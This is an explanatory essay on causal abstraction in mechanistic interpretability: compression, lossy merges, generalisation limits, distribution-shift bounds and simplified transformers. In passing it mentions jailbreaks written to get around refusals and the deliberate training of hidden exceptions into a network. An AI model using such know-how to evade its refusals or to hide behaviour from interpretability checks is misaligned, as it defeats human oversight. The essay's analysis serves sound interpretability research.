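$$L(N) = L(E) + L(N \mid E)$$

Here $L(E)$, the length of the explanation $E$, measures its complexity. $L(N \mid E)$ measures lost fidelity as the number of extra bits needed to correct $E$ so that it reproduces the behaviour of the network $N$.

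The flawed adding network, which goes wrong when X and Y are both 9, shows what this adds to an error rate. Listing its 10 faulty inputs individually takes about 78 bits, because there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 inputs from 1,000. Describing them by their shared pattern takes about 7 bits, because you only have to pick out one of 100 pairs. Both descriptions need a few more bits to specify the correction. The error rate is 1% either way, but a remainder with a pattern takes far fewer bits to put back into the model than one without.

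Gauderis and colleagues let the user set a minimum fidelity, then look for the least complex explanation that reaches it. They do this instead of minimising the sum because we know a network completely, whereas a statistician has to allow for noise in the data. If the minimum is 99% agreement on outputs, the simple adder passes, and the search picks it over the version with a clause for the double nine because it's about 7 bits shorter. The chosen explanation then leaves out the only part of the computation that goes wrong.

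Their own fidelity requirement is stricter than agreement on outputs. Every component the explanation covers must be reconstructible from it to within a tolerance $\epsilon$, under an error measure the user chooses. The reconstructed parts combine into exactly the right whole if $\epsilon$ is zero, but if it is positive, small errors can grow, as they did in the double pendulum simulation.

The length of an explanation in human terms is hard to measure directly, so they prove an upper bound:

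$$L(E) \le L(D) + \sum_{f} L(f) + L(I)$$

$D$ is the wiring diagram of the network's components, $f$ stands for each component in turn, and $I$ is the method for translating them into human terms. A computer can work on the wiring and components, but the length of the translation method, $L(I)$, depends on the reader. Restructuring a network's description shortens the total only if it saves at least as much on wiring and components as it adds to interpretation. Gauderis and colleagues call this condition the parsimony criterion.

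Writing out the adding network as tables shows the effect of restructuring. A single table with 1,000 outputs, each between 0 and 27, takes about 4,800 bits. Two tables, one from X and Y to S and another from S and Z to the output, take about 1,340 bits in total, plus a few for the wiring. The split saves more than two-thirds of the length without using the fact that both tables perform addition. Further splitting would eventually stop helping, because each new component is simpler but needs more wiring.

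The example also shows how much the measure depends on the description language. In a language with a symbol for addition, the correct adder has a very short description, and including the flaw makes it longer. In a table, the flaw adds no length, because it only changes one entry from 18 to 17. Gauderis and colleagues therefore choose a code that gives short descriptions to structure they expect people to find easy, such as sparse or hierarchical structure. If the code ranks descriptions in the same order as human difficulty, compression is guaranteed to satisfy the parsimony criterion. Whether a code does so is an empirical question, and the paper is theoretical. To argue that such codes are worth looking for, Gauderis and colleagues conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. They call this the weak principle of explanatory optimism,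 and none of their proofs depend on it.

Wiring diagrams may also stay manageable for a more general reason. The paper cites a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into a polynomial number of smaller functions, each depending on only a few variables. The number of parts therefore doesn't grow exponentially, but it can still be far more than anyone could read.

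### When merging values loses nothing

Most of the savings in a causal abstraction come from merging low-level values into a single high-level one. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, state exactly when this is safe. They call the requirement the abstract invariance condition:

$$\tau(v_1) = \tau(v_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \tau(f(v_1, u)) = \tau(f(v_2, u))$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are two low-level states, $\tau$ translates them into high-level values, $f$ stands for the low-level rules, and $u$ is any setting of the background factors that the model doesn't explain. If two states have the same high-level value, their effects must also have the same high-level values, whatever the background. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a fully consistent high-level model exists if and only if the low-level model, or an equivalent one, satisfies this condition.

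They put numbers on the cholesterol example that Rubenstein and colleagues used to illustrate a failed abstraction. HDL and LDL can each be low (0) or high (1), and the risk of heart disease depends on both:

| HDL | LDL | Risk of heart disease | Sum (LDL + HDL) | Difference (LDL − HDL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |

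The sum fails because a total of 1 covers one combination with a risk of 0.9 and another with a risk of 0.1, so no high-level model that uses the sum can give the right risk for both. The difference works because the two combinations it merges both have a risk of 0.1. Both variables reduce four combinations to three values, but only the sum loses information about the risk of heart disease. Three of the four combinations carry the same risk, so a yes-or-no variable for "high LDL and low HDL" would be even more compact than the difference and just as accurate about heart disease.

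How much fidelity a compact abstraction gives up depends on which values you merge. A poorly chosen abstraction can be both larger and less accurate than a well-chosen one.

You can check this condition directly in a neural network. To test whether (4, 5) and (3, 6) can share the value S = 9, you swap their activations at L, as in causal scrubbing, and see whether the output changes for any value of Z. But the number of pairs to check grows quickly with the number of inputs.

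An abstraction can go wrong even when every merge is safe. In another of Xia and Bareinboim's examples, a cancer drug helps only wealthy patients, who are also more likely to take both of its doses. A high-level model keeps two variables, whether the patient completed the treatment and whether they recovered. Fitted to the records in the obvious way, it correctly gives a recovery rate of about 85% among patients who took both doses. But it also predicts 85% if everyone had to take both, when the correct rate is 50%. A different model with the same two variables gets both rates right because it includes a background factor that affects both treatment and recovery. The error came from fitting the first model to observations alone, and a larger model fitted that way could have the same error. Xia and Bareinboim show that a high-level model that matches observations will almost never also match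 the effects of interventions unless something else constrains it.

### What a lossy merge costs

Sometimes no safe merge makes the abstraction small enough to be useful. For such cases, Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, keep the unsafe merge and treat the high-level value as a distribution over the low-level values that map to it. Setting total cholesterol to 1 then means choosing one of the two matching combinations at random, with stated probabilities. In their earlier example, the two are equally common, so the average risk is 0.5. That is reasonable for a population but wrong for every patient in it, since each has a risk of either 0.1 or 0.9.

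The average also depends on the proportions. Their main example has two insurance companies that sell three plans. A customer's claim succeeds with probability 0.9 under the first plan, 0.1 under the second and 0.9 under the third. The first two plans are cheap and the third is expensive, so an analyst might merge the plans into "cheap" and "expensive". Of all the plans that company A sells, 40% are the good cheap plan and 10% are the bad one. At company B, these proportions are the other way round. The chance that a claim on a cheap plan succeeds is therefore

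$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.5} = 0.74$$

at company A, and by the same calculation 0.26 at company B. If customers move from A to B, the apparent effect of a cheap plan falls by almost two-thirds, although none of the plans has changed.

In a neural network, a lossy high-level variable can therefore have a stable, measurable effect on the test inputs and a quite different effect on other inputs, even though the network hasn't changed. The variable "expensive" doesn't have this problem, because only one plan corresponds to it. The 2025 paper notes that the condition often fails when people compress data into fewer dimensions without checking what the lost information was for. Simplifying a network by reducing the rank of its weight matrices carries the same risk.

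### Are leaky abstractions the exception or the rule?

Programmers call an abstraction leaky if details it was supposed to hide still affect the result. Almost every abstraction of a trained network leaks to some extent. *Research agenda* accepts this, but starts with exact consistency and leaves leaks for later. It expects that accounting for them will require a moderate addition and leave the main ideas intact. The simpler step function would return probabilities instead of a single next state, and the theory would need a distribution over inputs or memory states.

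One can also argue that approximate abstractions should take priority. If exact abstractions hardly ever occur in the systems of interest, a theory of them covers only a few special cases. The useful questions are how far an abstraction deviates from the network, which inputs cause the deviation, and whether it matters for a given purpose. Theorems that assume exact consistency can't settle these questions, so on this view a safety result that holds only for exact abstractions leaves most of the work undone.

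Xia and Bareinboim (2025) extended the definitions to lossy merges, much as the post expected, by putting probabilities in the high-level model. Their theory includes the exact theory as a special case, so the earlier work is still useful. But whether a lossy abstraction holds depends on a distribution over the details it leaves out, as well as on the network itself, and someone has to supply that distribution. People who want to use an abstraction on unfamiliar inputs usually don't know what the distribution will be, so for that purpose I would make leaks central to the theory.

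### Using different models for different inputs

In practice, leaks produce an IIA between chance and 100%, and a score such as 70% is hard to interpret. The high-level model might be right about most inputs or misleading about all of them. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) try to distinguish these cases by letting different high-level models apply to different inputs.

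They fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They then used DAS on each of its 12 layers to look for a single intermediate variable P, aligned with a 256-dimensional part of the activations. Their seven hypotheses were that P is one of the numbers (X, Y or Z), the sum of two of them (X + Y, Y + Z or X + Z), or the full total.

The full total fitted perfectly at every layer, but this only shows that those 256 dimensions carry everything the output depends on. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model because it doesn't describe how the network gets to the answer. Up to layer 4, the three single-number models also fitted well, so the network had not yet started adding. By layer 11, only the full total fitted. In between, the scores changed gradually and only the trivial model fitted perfectly, though the model with X + Y and Z did better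 than the rest. X + Y probably beat the other pairs because GPT-2 processes its input from left to right, so at Y it has access to X but not Z.

A combined model divides the inputs into groups and assigns a high-level model to each. For illustration, it could compute X + Y first when X is at most 3, Y + Z first when X is from 4 to 6, and the total directly when X is larger. Variables that don't apply to an input hold an empty value. Pîslar and colleagues define the strength of a combined model as the share of inputs to which it assigns an informative model:

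$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{trivial}}|}{|\text{all inputs}|}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{trivial}}$ is the set of inputs left to the trivial model. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect fidelity and zero strength. Assigning every input to "X + Y first" gives full strength, with whatever fidelity that hypothesis has.

To find the groups, they tested every pair of inputs under every informative hypothesis. Each pair allows two interchange interventions, since either input can be the base, so a pair scores 0, 0.5 or 1. For each hypothesis, a program ranked the inputs by their total score with the others and added them to a group one at a time, stopping before the group's average score fell below a chosen threshold. The program assigned the largest group to its hypothesis, then repeated the process on the remaining inputs. It assigned any inputs that no hypothesis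 could handle to the trivial model. The method is greedy, so a better division may exist.

On the addition task, they applied this to layer 7. At thresholds between 0.9 and 1, combined models explained more of the inputs than any of their parts alone, and the combination of all the hypotheses explained the most. At 0.8, the advantage disappeared.

The second task was to work out whether a Boolean expression such as "not (not X and Y)" is true. Each of three negations could be present or absent, and "or" could replace "and". The fine-tuned network got all 64 inputs right. It might evaluate the inner parts first and apply the outer negation last, or it might start by moving the outer negation inside using De Morgan's laws, so that "not (not X and Y)" becomes "X or not Y". Pîslar and colleagues derived several hypotheses from these two algorithms and tested them at layer 10. With fidelity fixed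 at 100%, single models explained at most half of the inputs in the comparisons they describe. One combination of models explained 48 inputs (75%), and another explained 56 (88%). The second combination paired a model that tracks whether X has a negation in front of it with one that tracks X's side of the expression after the outer negation has moved inside.

At a threshold of 0.8, though, every model, single or combined, explained all 64 inputs. The hypotheses differ on what layer 10 contains, but an IIA of 0.8 was too low to distinguish any of them. Since the answer is always true or false, even an unrelated hypothesis will often be right by luck. An IIA of 80% on a task like this is therefore very weak support for the proposed algorithm.

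The combined models' higher scores are not directly comparable to an ordinary IIA, because the threshold applies only to swaps between two inputs in the same group, while an ordinary IIA would also include swaps between groups. The program also chose the groups using the same interventions that determined their scores. It tested every possible input, so the results completely describe these two small tasks, but they don't show that the method would sort new inputs correctly.

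Strength also doesn't measure compactness, because it counts how many inputs a hypothesis covers and ignores the length of the rule that divides them. This hardly matters for a rule as simple as "X is at most 3". But the program produces a list of inputs, and assigning 1,000 inputs to three models one by one can take almost 1,600 bits, more than the 1,340 bits it took to write out the whole adding task as two tables. A compact explanation needs a short description of the division, which would also make it possible to assign new inputs to a group. The bucketing method of Puyin and colleagues is closer to this, because it looks for what distinguishes the badly explained inputs from the rest.

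The gradual change between layers 4 and 11 also has more than one possible explanation. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the network represents different quantities for different inputs. It could instead hold an incomplete version of X + Y on every input while some of the information travels by another route. Whether a swap succeeds would then depend on the numbers involved, and dividing the inputs would still describe which swaps succeed, but not what the network does.

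### Changing the network to fit a smaller description

The approaches above take the network as given. Researchers can also change it, or replace parts of it, until a compact description fits better. Interchange intervention training, for example, uses an objective like that of DAS but adjusts the network's weights instead of the alignment map. A high IIA on the training interventions is expected after this, so evidence that the description fits has to come from interventions not used in training.

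Gauderis and colleagues arrange other methods by how closely they follow the network's original structure. Early work explained networks in terms of individual neurons. Later methods replace the network piece by piece. A transcoder, for instance, replaces a layer with a substitute that has only a few units active at a time, and an attribution graph traces how such units affect each other on a particular prompt. The difference between the real layer's output and the substitute's is part of the remainder. Researchers can add this difference back to make the final output match the original network's, but the difference remains unexplained.

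Other methods give up the original structure altogether. One example, according to Gauderis and colleagues, is the work of Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who train transformers with most of their weights set to zero. Gauderis and colleagues cite this work and transcoders as practical evidence that compression often produces parts people can interpret. In their terms, these methods have mainly reduced the length of the wiring and the components, while researchers have done less to reduce the work of interpreting the parts.

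However, a sparse network trained from scratch is a different network from an ordinary one, so a perfect abstraction of it helps explain the ordinary network only if the two work in the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* gives a way to test this without knowing the algorithm. The experimenter makes variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't change how it does the task. They then check whether each network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. Resemblance is measured by how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. The resulting score, congruity, is near 0 if each network always resembles its own variants more and near 1 if there is no consistent difference.

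The paper first tries this on transformers that use known algorithms to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms are based on sorting and two on counting, and each has 100 versions. Congruity was high between versions of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and only 0.01 between sorting and counting. On indirect object identification in older language models, it averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier circuit studies also found that the two families use different circuits. The paper concludes that for this task, interpreting the 160-million-parameter Pythia model is enough to understand the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

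That would be a large saving, but the conclusion covers only the algorithm the models share on ordinary examples of the task. A correct adding network and the flawed one would probably have high congruity, since they differ on only one pair of digits in a hundred. Someone who studied the correct network instead of the flawed one would learn how both add, but would never find the error at nine plus nine.

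## Why does a fit on one set of inputs not guarantee a fit on others?

An abstraction can match a network on every tested input under every tested intervention and still be wrong about an untested input. The online post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* shows this with a network small enough to check by hand.

### An abstraction that credits the wrong input

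The network has two inputs, X1 and X2, each either 0 or 1. A middle variable, X3, copies X1, and the output copies X3, so X2 has no effect on the output. The tests use only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), where X1 and X2 are equal.

The proposed high-level model is a chain in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. Its alignment map pairs Y2 with X3 and Y3 with the output, which is right, but it pairs Y1 with X2. The model therefore attributes the output to the wrong input. The first four rows below cover every test, because setting X3 to the value it already has changes nothing:

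| Input (X1, X2) | X3 and Y2 | Network's X2, X3 and output | Model's Y1, Y2 and Y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | left alone | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | set to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | left alone | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | set to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0), not in the tests | left alone | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The model passes all the tests, but on (1, 0) it predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

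Interventions on X3 can't expose the mistake because they override the step that the model gets wrong. They show that X3 controls the output, but not whether X3 gets its value from X1 or X2. An experimenter can find that out only by changing X1 or X2 alone, which creates an input outside the allowed set.

The two models are equivalent on the permitted inputs, so you could call the abstraction valid there. But the post's author argues that we interpret a network to learn how it works and then use that knowledge to predict its outputs on new inputs. An explanation that credits X2 is wrong about how the network works, even while all its predictions are right. The author concludes that this is a fundamental limitation of causal abstraction as a source of mechanistic understanding or guarantees, and says that similar definitions, including one in the general theory by Geiger and colleagues, have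 the same problem. The author doubts there is an easy fix but gives no argument for this.

Test sets for language models contain many such coincidences. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts that differ in some way. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them, however much data it has. In the paper's example about refusals, an experiment can show that changing a model's activations affects how often it refuses under the tested conditions, but not that the effect carries over to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals).

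Papers often leave this limit unstated. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could interpret about half of them as stronger than the evidence supported. A common problem was generalising from a single set of inputs. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", so it is a rough measure of wording and doesn't show that half of the findings are wrong.

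### Stating the condition

A commenter on the puzzle suggested adding "X1 = X2" to the explanation as an explicit condition. The commenter wanted to allow explanations of the normal case, because networks sometimes learn mechanisms that work on almost all the inputs they normally get but fail on adversarial examples. The author agreed that the condition would make the predictions correct, but not that it would make the explanation good.

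"If X1 = X2, the output equals X2" is a true statement about the network, and you can check the condition on each new input, so the statement guarantees the output whenever the condition holds. Someone who wants to change the network's behaviour needs more than this, because disconnecting X2 would have no effect.

Geiger and colleagues took a similar approach in their 2021 study of language models that judge how two sentences relate. They looked for the largest set of examples in which interchange interventions succeeded between any two, and stated that their analysis was valid only on such sets. But such a set is a list of examples, so you can't use it to determine whether a new example belongs to it.

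Writing a usable condition for a language model is harder than writing one for the puzzle. The test prompts may have similar lengths, formats and vocabulary, as well as shared regularities that nobody has noticed. The condition has to include the regularities that affect the network, but tests can't show whether a regularity has an effect if it never varies in them.

### Another network always fits the same tests

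Another commenter argued that the problem is more general, because identifying a causal model always takes assumptions about its inputs. The author agreed and gave a simple construction. Number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose an abstraction matches a network $N$ on inputs 1 to $n$. Now define a second network:

$$N^+(j) = \begin{cases} N(j) & \text{if } j \le n \\ x & \text{if } j > n \end{cases}$$

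Here $x$ is any output that differs from the abstraction's prediction for input $n + 1$. On the tested inputs, $N^+$ follows the same rules as $N$, so every intervention has the same effect. The abstraction therefore passes the same tests on $N^+$ but fails on input $n + 1$. The construction works for any abstraction, as long as the network could produce some output that the abstraction doesn't predict.

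Suppose an experimenter tests an adding network on 999 of the 1,000 digit triples, leaving out (9, 9, 9), and tries all 998,001 pairs of base and source inputs. A correct adder passes, and so does a network with an extra rule that outputs 0 if its input is exactly (9, 9, 9). No test on the other 999 inputs can distinguish the two networks by their behaviour.

The author finds this unsurprising and sees no reason to expect causal abstractions to guarantee generalisation. A guarantee would need assumptions that rule out networks like $N^+$, and the author thinks interpretability researchers should pay more attention to what those assumptions could be.

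One possible reason to expect a fit to hold on other inputs is that training tends to produce simple rules. A special case for (9, 9, 9) makes a network's description longer, and Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn and generalise in ways that favour short descriptions. This makes arbitrary exceptions less likely but doesn't rule them out, and someone could deliberately train an exception into a network.

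The same paper separates the claim that a system implements an algorithm from the claim that the algorithm explains what the system will do next. Its example is a child who learns hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child has learned the general algorithm, they should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. To do so, they must turn the arrows into the same internal values, "same" or "different", that the faces produced. If they can't, the earlier tests found at best a representation of sameness for a limited range of objects. Likewise, a network's perfect IIA on familiar inputs doesn't show that it will apply the same algorithm to unfamiliar ones.

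Geiger and colleagues therefore want stricter limits on alignment maps when the aim is to predict behaviour on new inputs. They argue that the map should use encodings that are natural for the network, and that what counts as natural may depend on how the network learns. They suggest that linear maps may sometimes be suitable, but expect the right limits to vary between systems and tasks.

Sometimes the map itself fails to generalise. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports that a flexible map trained on indirect object identification prompts had low IIA on test prompts that shared no names with the training prompts. The paper proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on unseen inputs. Testing on deliberately different inputs can therefore help detect maps that have memorised their training examples, but a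 map that passes may still fail on inputs that differ in some other way.

### What a known shift allows

Some guarantees still hold if you can limit how much the inputs will change. Let $P$ be the distribution of inputs in the tests, $Q$ the distribution in use, and $A$ the set of inputs on which the network and the abstraction give different outputs. The tests measure $P(A)$, the probability of a disagreement in testing, but the user needs to know $Q(A)$.

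The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \max_B |Q(B) - P(B)|$$

Since $A$ is one of the sets $B$, the probability of $A$ can't rise by more than this distance:

$$Q(A) \le P(A) + \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

Another bound applies if no input is more than $C$ times as likely in use as in testing. Adding up the probabilities of the inputs in $A$ gives

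$$Q(A) = \sum_{x \in A} Q(x) \le C \sum_{x \in A} P(x) = C\,P(A)$$

With 1% disagreement in testing and $C = 20$, the abstraction may be wrong on up to 20% of inputs in use.

The flawed adding network, which errs on nine plus nine, shows when this happens. In testing, all 1,000 inputs are equally likely. In the first two rows below, the shift raises the probability of one pair of digits to 20% and leaves the other 990 triples equally likely:

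| Inputs in use | C | TV | Most disagreement the bounds allow | Actual disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = Y = 9 in 20% of cases | 20 | 0.19 | 20% | 20% |
| X = Y = 0 in 20% of cases | 20 | 0.19 | 20% | 0.8% |
| Always (9, 9, 4) | 1,000 | 0.999 | 100% | 100% |
| Only two-digit numbers | no finite value | 1 | 100% | unknown |

The first two shifts are equally large, but only the first moves probability towards the errors. The bounds depend on the size of a shift but not its direction, so they have to allow for the worse case. In the third row, an adversary always enters an input that exposes the flaw, and neither bound gives any protection. In the last row, the inputs in testing and in use don't overlap, so the bounds are uninformative.

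If only some of the new inputs are of an untested kind, you can count all of those as disagreements and add the bound for the rest. If 5% of the inputs are of an untested kind and $C = 20$ for the rest, the disagreement rate is at most 5% + 20% = 25%.

These figures treat $P(A)$ as known, but in practice it is estimated from a sample. With Asiaee's margin of error for 5,000 samples, a measured disagreement of 1% could really be 2.9%, which raises the limit from 20% to 58% when $C = 20$.

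For text, $C$ can grow quickly with length. Suppose a change in writing style makes each token at most 1.1 times as likely as before, given the tokens that precede it. Over 50 tokens, the probability of a whole prompt could rise by a factor of $1.1^{50}$, or about 117. The bound would then exceed 100%, even if the original disagreement was only 1%. A smaller $C$ may hold for a particular shift, but justifying it requires knowing a lot about the new inputs in advance. Without a limit on the shift, a guarantee would need a proof that covers every possible input.

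### Do stricter tests cover more inputs?

Interchange interventions put a network into states that no ordinary input produces, but this extends the tests only to computation after the point of intervention, so they still don't cover unusual inputs.

Suppose an adding network computes S = X + Y correctly at L but gives the wrong total when S is 18 and Z is 9. Only the input (9, 9, 9) triggers this error, and the experimenter has left it out. They can still find the error by copying the activations at L from a run on (9, 9, 0) into a run on (0, 0, 9), which combines S = 18 from the first run with Z = 9 from the second.

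The original flawed network makes its mistake earlier, when it computes L from X and Y. If the experimenter leaves out all ten inputs in which X and Y are both 9, 990 inputs remain, which give 980,100 combinations of base and source. The simple adder passes on every combination because none of them makes the network add nine and nine. The puzzle's abstraction also passes for the same reason, as its error is in the step before X3.

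Strict tests can also reject an explanation because of failures that would never occur in use. For example, an intervention on the adding network can set S to 9 while X + Y is 3. The network might then behave differently from the simple adder, even though it follows the adder on every real input. This failure would show that the high-level model leaves out some of the mechanism, but it wouldn't make the model's predictions of ordinary outputs less accurate.

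A high IIA doesn't strictly guarantee accuracy even on the tested inputs. Of the adding network's million combinations of base and source, only 1,000 use the same input for both, which amounts to running the network normally. An abstraction could therefore have an IIA of 99.9% and still disagree with the network on every ordinary run. This is very unlikely in practice, but anyone who wants to bound $Q(A)$ should measure agreement on ordinary inputs separately.

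Erik compared three tests and sees no obvious reason to prefer any one of them for predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. He considers the benefit of stricter tests poorly understood. Stricter tests also make an acceptable explanation harder to find and may force it to include more of the network.

The examples suggest that strict tests help most when unfamiliar inputs produce new combinations of familiar internal values, and much less when the network processes those inputs differently. You usually can't tell in advance which will happen, so interventions can't replace testing a wider range of inputs.

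### Abstractions trained to withstand a shift

Total variation distance can treat a tiny change to every input as a complete change. If you brighten every image in a test set slightly, the old and new sets may have no image in common, and the bounds above become useless. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) measures shifts by how far they move the data. The 2-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. Moving every point by 0.1 gives a distance of at most 0.1, even if no new point coincides with an old one.

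Their causal models compute each variable from its causes and then add independent random noise. A shift is a change in the distribution of the noise. They consider every shift that keeps this distribution within a radius $\varepsilon_\ell$ of the observed one for the low-level model, and within $\varepsilon_h$ for the high-level model. Earlier methods for learning abstractions effectively set both radii to zero. Beckers and Halpern's stricter definitions correspond to an infinite radius, which would require agreement under every possible distribution.

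The abstraction map is a matrix $T$ that turns low-level values into high-level ones. The method, DiRoCA, alternates between finding the shift that causes the largest average mismatch and adjusting $T$ to reduce it. For any $T$, the worst-case mismatch $\zeta(T)$ satisfies

$$\zeta(T) \le \mathbb{E}_{\iota}\Big[\big(r_h + \|Z_T^{\iota}\| + r_\ell \|T\|_2\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\iota$ is an intervention, and $\|Z_T^{\iota}\|$ is the size of the mismatch on the original data. The terms $r_\ell$ and $r_h$ are the radii multiplied by the square root of the number of samples, and $\|T\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $T$ can stretch a change in its input. The bound holds because a low-level shift of size $r_\ell$ can add at most $r_\ell\|T\|_2$ to the mismatch, and a high-level shift of size $r_h$ can add at most $r_h$. For a single intervention with an original mismatch of 2, $r_\ell = r_h =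 1$ and $\|T\|_2 = 3$, the squared mismatch could rise from 4 to at most $(2 + 3 + 1)^2 = 36$.

The formula changes the noise but keeps fixed the part of each variable that comes from its causes. In a chain of causes, however, changing an early variable's noise would also change the later variables. The bound is therefore easiest to interpret as covering limited changes added directly to the variables' values.

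Felekis and colleagues tested DiRoCA on small simulated systems, battery manufacturing data and coloured images of handwritten digits. They added random noise to the test data and measured the abstraction error, comparing DiRoCA with methods that include the same training without protection against shifts. With all the test data shifted, the average errors on the last two were:

| Method | Battery manufacturing | Coloured digits |
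|---|---|---|
| Same training, both radii zero | 320 | 22,201 |
| Best other method | 357 | 471 |
| DiRoCA, radius from theory | 297 | 215 |
| DiRoCA, best radius tried | 268 | 48 |

The improvement on the digits is large. The differences on the battery data are much less impressive because the standard deviations are around 150. On the linear simulations, the unprotected method did slightly better than DiRoCA when there was little or no shift, because DiRoCA sacrifices some accuracy on normal data to guard against the worst case.

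DiRoCA's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of radius. Two tests used a linear simulation of lung cancer diagnosis, one with altered equations and the other with a partly wrong match between low-level and high-level interventions. With the radius from theory, DiRoCA had errors of 459 and 500, compared with 306 and 339 for the unprotected method. The best radius reduced DiRoCA's errors to 304 and 327. On digits rotated by 30 degrees, its relative error was 102% with the radius from theory and 28% with the best one. But the researchers identified the best radius from its performance, which isn't possible when the shift is unknown.

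The theory sets the radius large enough that the set of distributions contains, with high probability, the one that produced the original data. This accounts for the limited sample size but gives no reason to think that a future shift will stay within the radius. For models with more than two variables, the radius shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the number of samples and $d$ is the number of variables in the larger model. Halving the radius therefore takes $2^d$ times as much data, which is 64 times as much for the six-variable lung cancer model and around $10^{231}$ times as much for the 768 activations at a single position in one layer of GPT-2 small.

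Large networks differ from these systems in other ways. The method assumes that researchers know both causal graphs, or have accurate estimates of them, and know which interventions correspond. Interpretability researchers know a network's own graph exactly, but they are still trying to establish the high-level graph and the matching interventions. The tokens in a prompt also aren't independent, and there is no obvious equivalent of adding a little noise to each of them. A sentence may keep its meaning when it is completely rewritten but reverse it when one word changes. Applying the method to language models would first require a measure of distance under which nearby prompts have similar effects on the network.

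## Do simplified models still match the network on unfamiliar inputs?

You can easily build a network by hand that an abstraction matches on the tested inputs but not on others. Only experiments can show whether this also happens with ordinary trained networks. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran an early and careful set of these experiments in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers, made copies with one part replaced by something simpler, and compared each copy with its original on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

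### Simplifying a network that matches brackets

The main experiment used strings of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] { }", with 20 types of bracket. The network predicts the next bracket. A closing bracket has to match the most recent opening bracket that is still open, which in this example is the "(" at the start. One way to find it is to track the depth, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The depths in the example are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, so the current depth is 1, and the last opening bracket at depth 1 is the "(".

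The trained networks have two layers with one attention head each. Roughly, the first head appears to read from the whole string and help compute the depth, and the second appears to use the depth to find the open bracket. To do so, the second head compares a 32-dimensional vector for the current position (the query) with one for each earlier position (the keys).

Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head in three ways. In rank reduction, they ran 1,000 training strings through the network, found the directions in which the keys and queries varied most, and dropped the others. In clustering, they replaced each key and query with the centre of the nearest cluster of such vectors. One-hot attention, which doesn't depend on any sample of inputs, leaves the keys and queries unchanged but makes the head read only from its highest-scoring position instead of a weighted mixture of positions.

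The training strings had at most ten levels of nesting. One test set used patterns of opening and closing brackets that had occurred in training, but with different bracket types. Another used new patterns, and a third had deeper nesting, up to 20 levels. The scores cover closing brackets at least ten positions away from their partners:

| Test strings | Accuracy of the network | Rank reduction and clustering | One-hot attention |
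|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns | 100% | close match | close match |
| New patterns | nearly 100% | worse than the network | close match |
| Deeper nesting | about 75% | worse than the network | slightly better than the network |

A copy of the network that kept only four of the 32 dimensions made nearly all the same predictions on familiar patterns. On new patterns, its predictions often differed from the network's, which were almost always right.

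New patterns are common even in data from the training source. Thirty brackets can form about 9.7 million balanced patterns, so a fresh sample from that source consists almost entirely of patterns the network hasn't seen. Friedman and colleagues report nearly identical results on such a sample and on the longer strings with new patterns. The test set of familiar patterns is the unusual one, because it contains only short strings. Part of this gap therefore comes from testing the simplified model on easy inputs, and only the deeper nesting is clearly out of distribution.

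The errors suggest that the simplified copies lost the detail needed to distinguish exact depths. The keys and queries prominently encode whether the depth is odd or even, but the exact depth takes finer detail. The simplified head tends to read from a position that is wrong by an even number of places, as if it had only the information that the depth was odd. On the deeper strings, a copy with eight dimensions failed at depths 11 and 12, where the network still succeeded. It made much the same mistakes as the network at shallow depths but different ones beyond ten, so it helps explain the network's errors at familiar depths but not at unfamiliar ones.

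Rank reduction keeps the features that vary most, which aren't always the ones that matter most. A rare feature may account for little of the variation in a sample and still determine the network's answer on unusual inputs. Friedman and colleagues think that fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs would reduce some of its mismatches with the network, but the simplification might still drop features that the network represents weakly.

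### Understating and overstating the network

Rank reduction and clustering made the network look worse at generalising than it is, while one-hot attention made it look better. On deeply nested strings, the network often gives the right bracket the highest attention score but also attends too much to other positions, which leads to a wrong answer. One-hot attention keeps only the highest-scoring position, so it avoids some of these mistakes.

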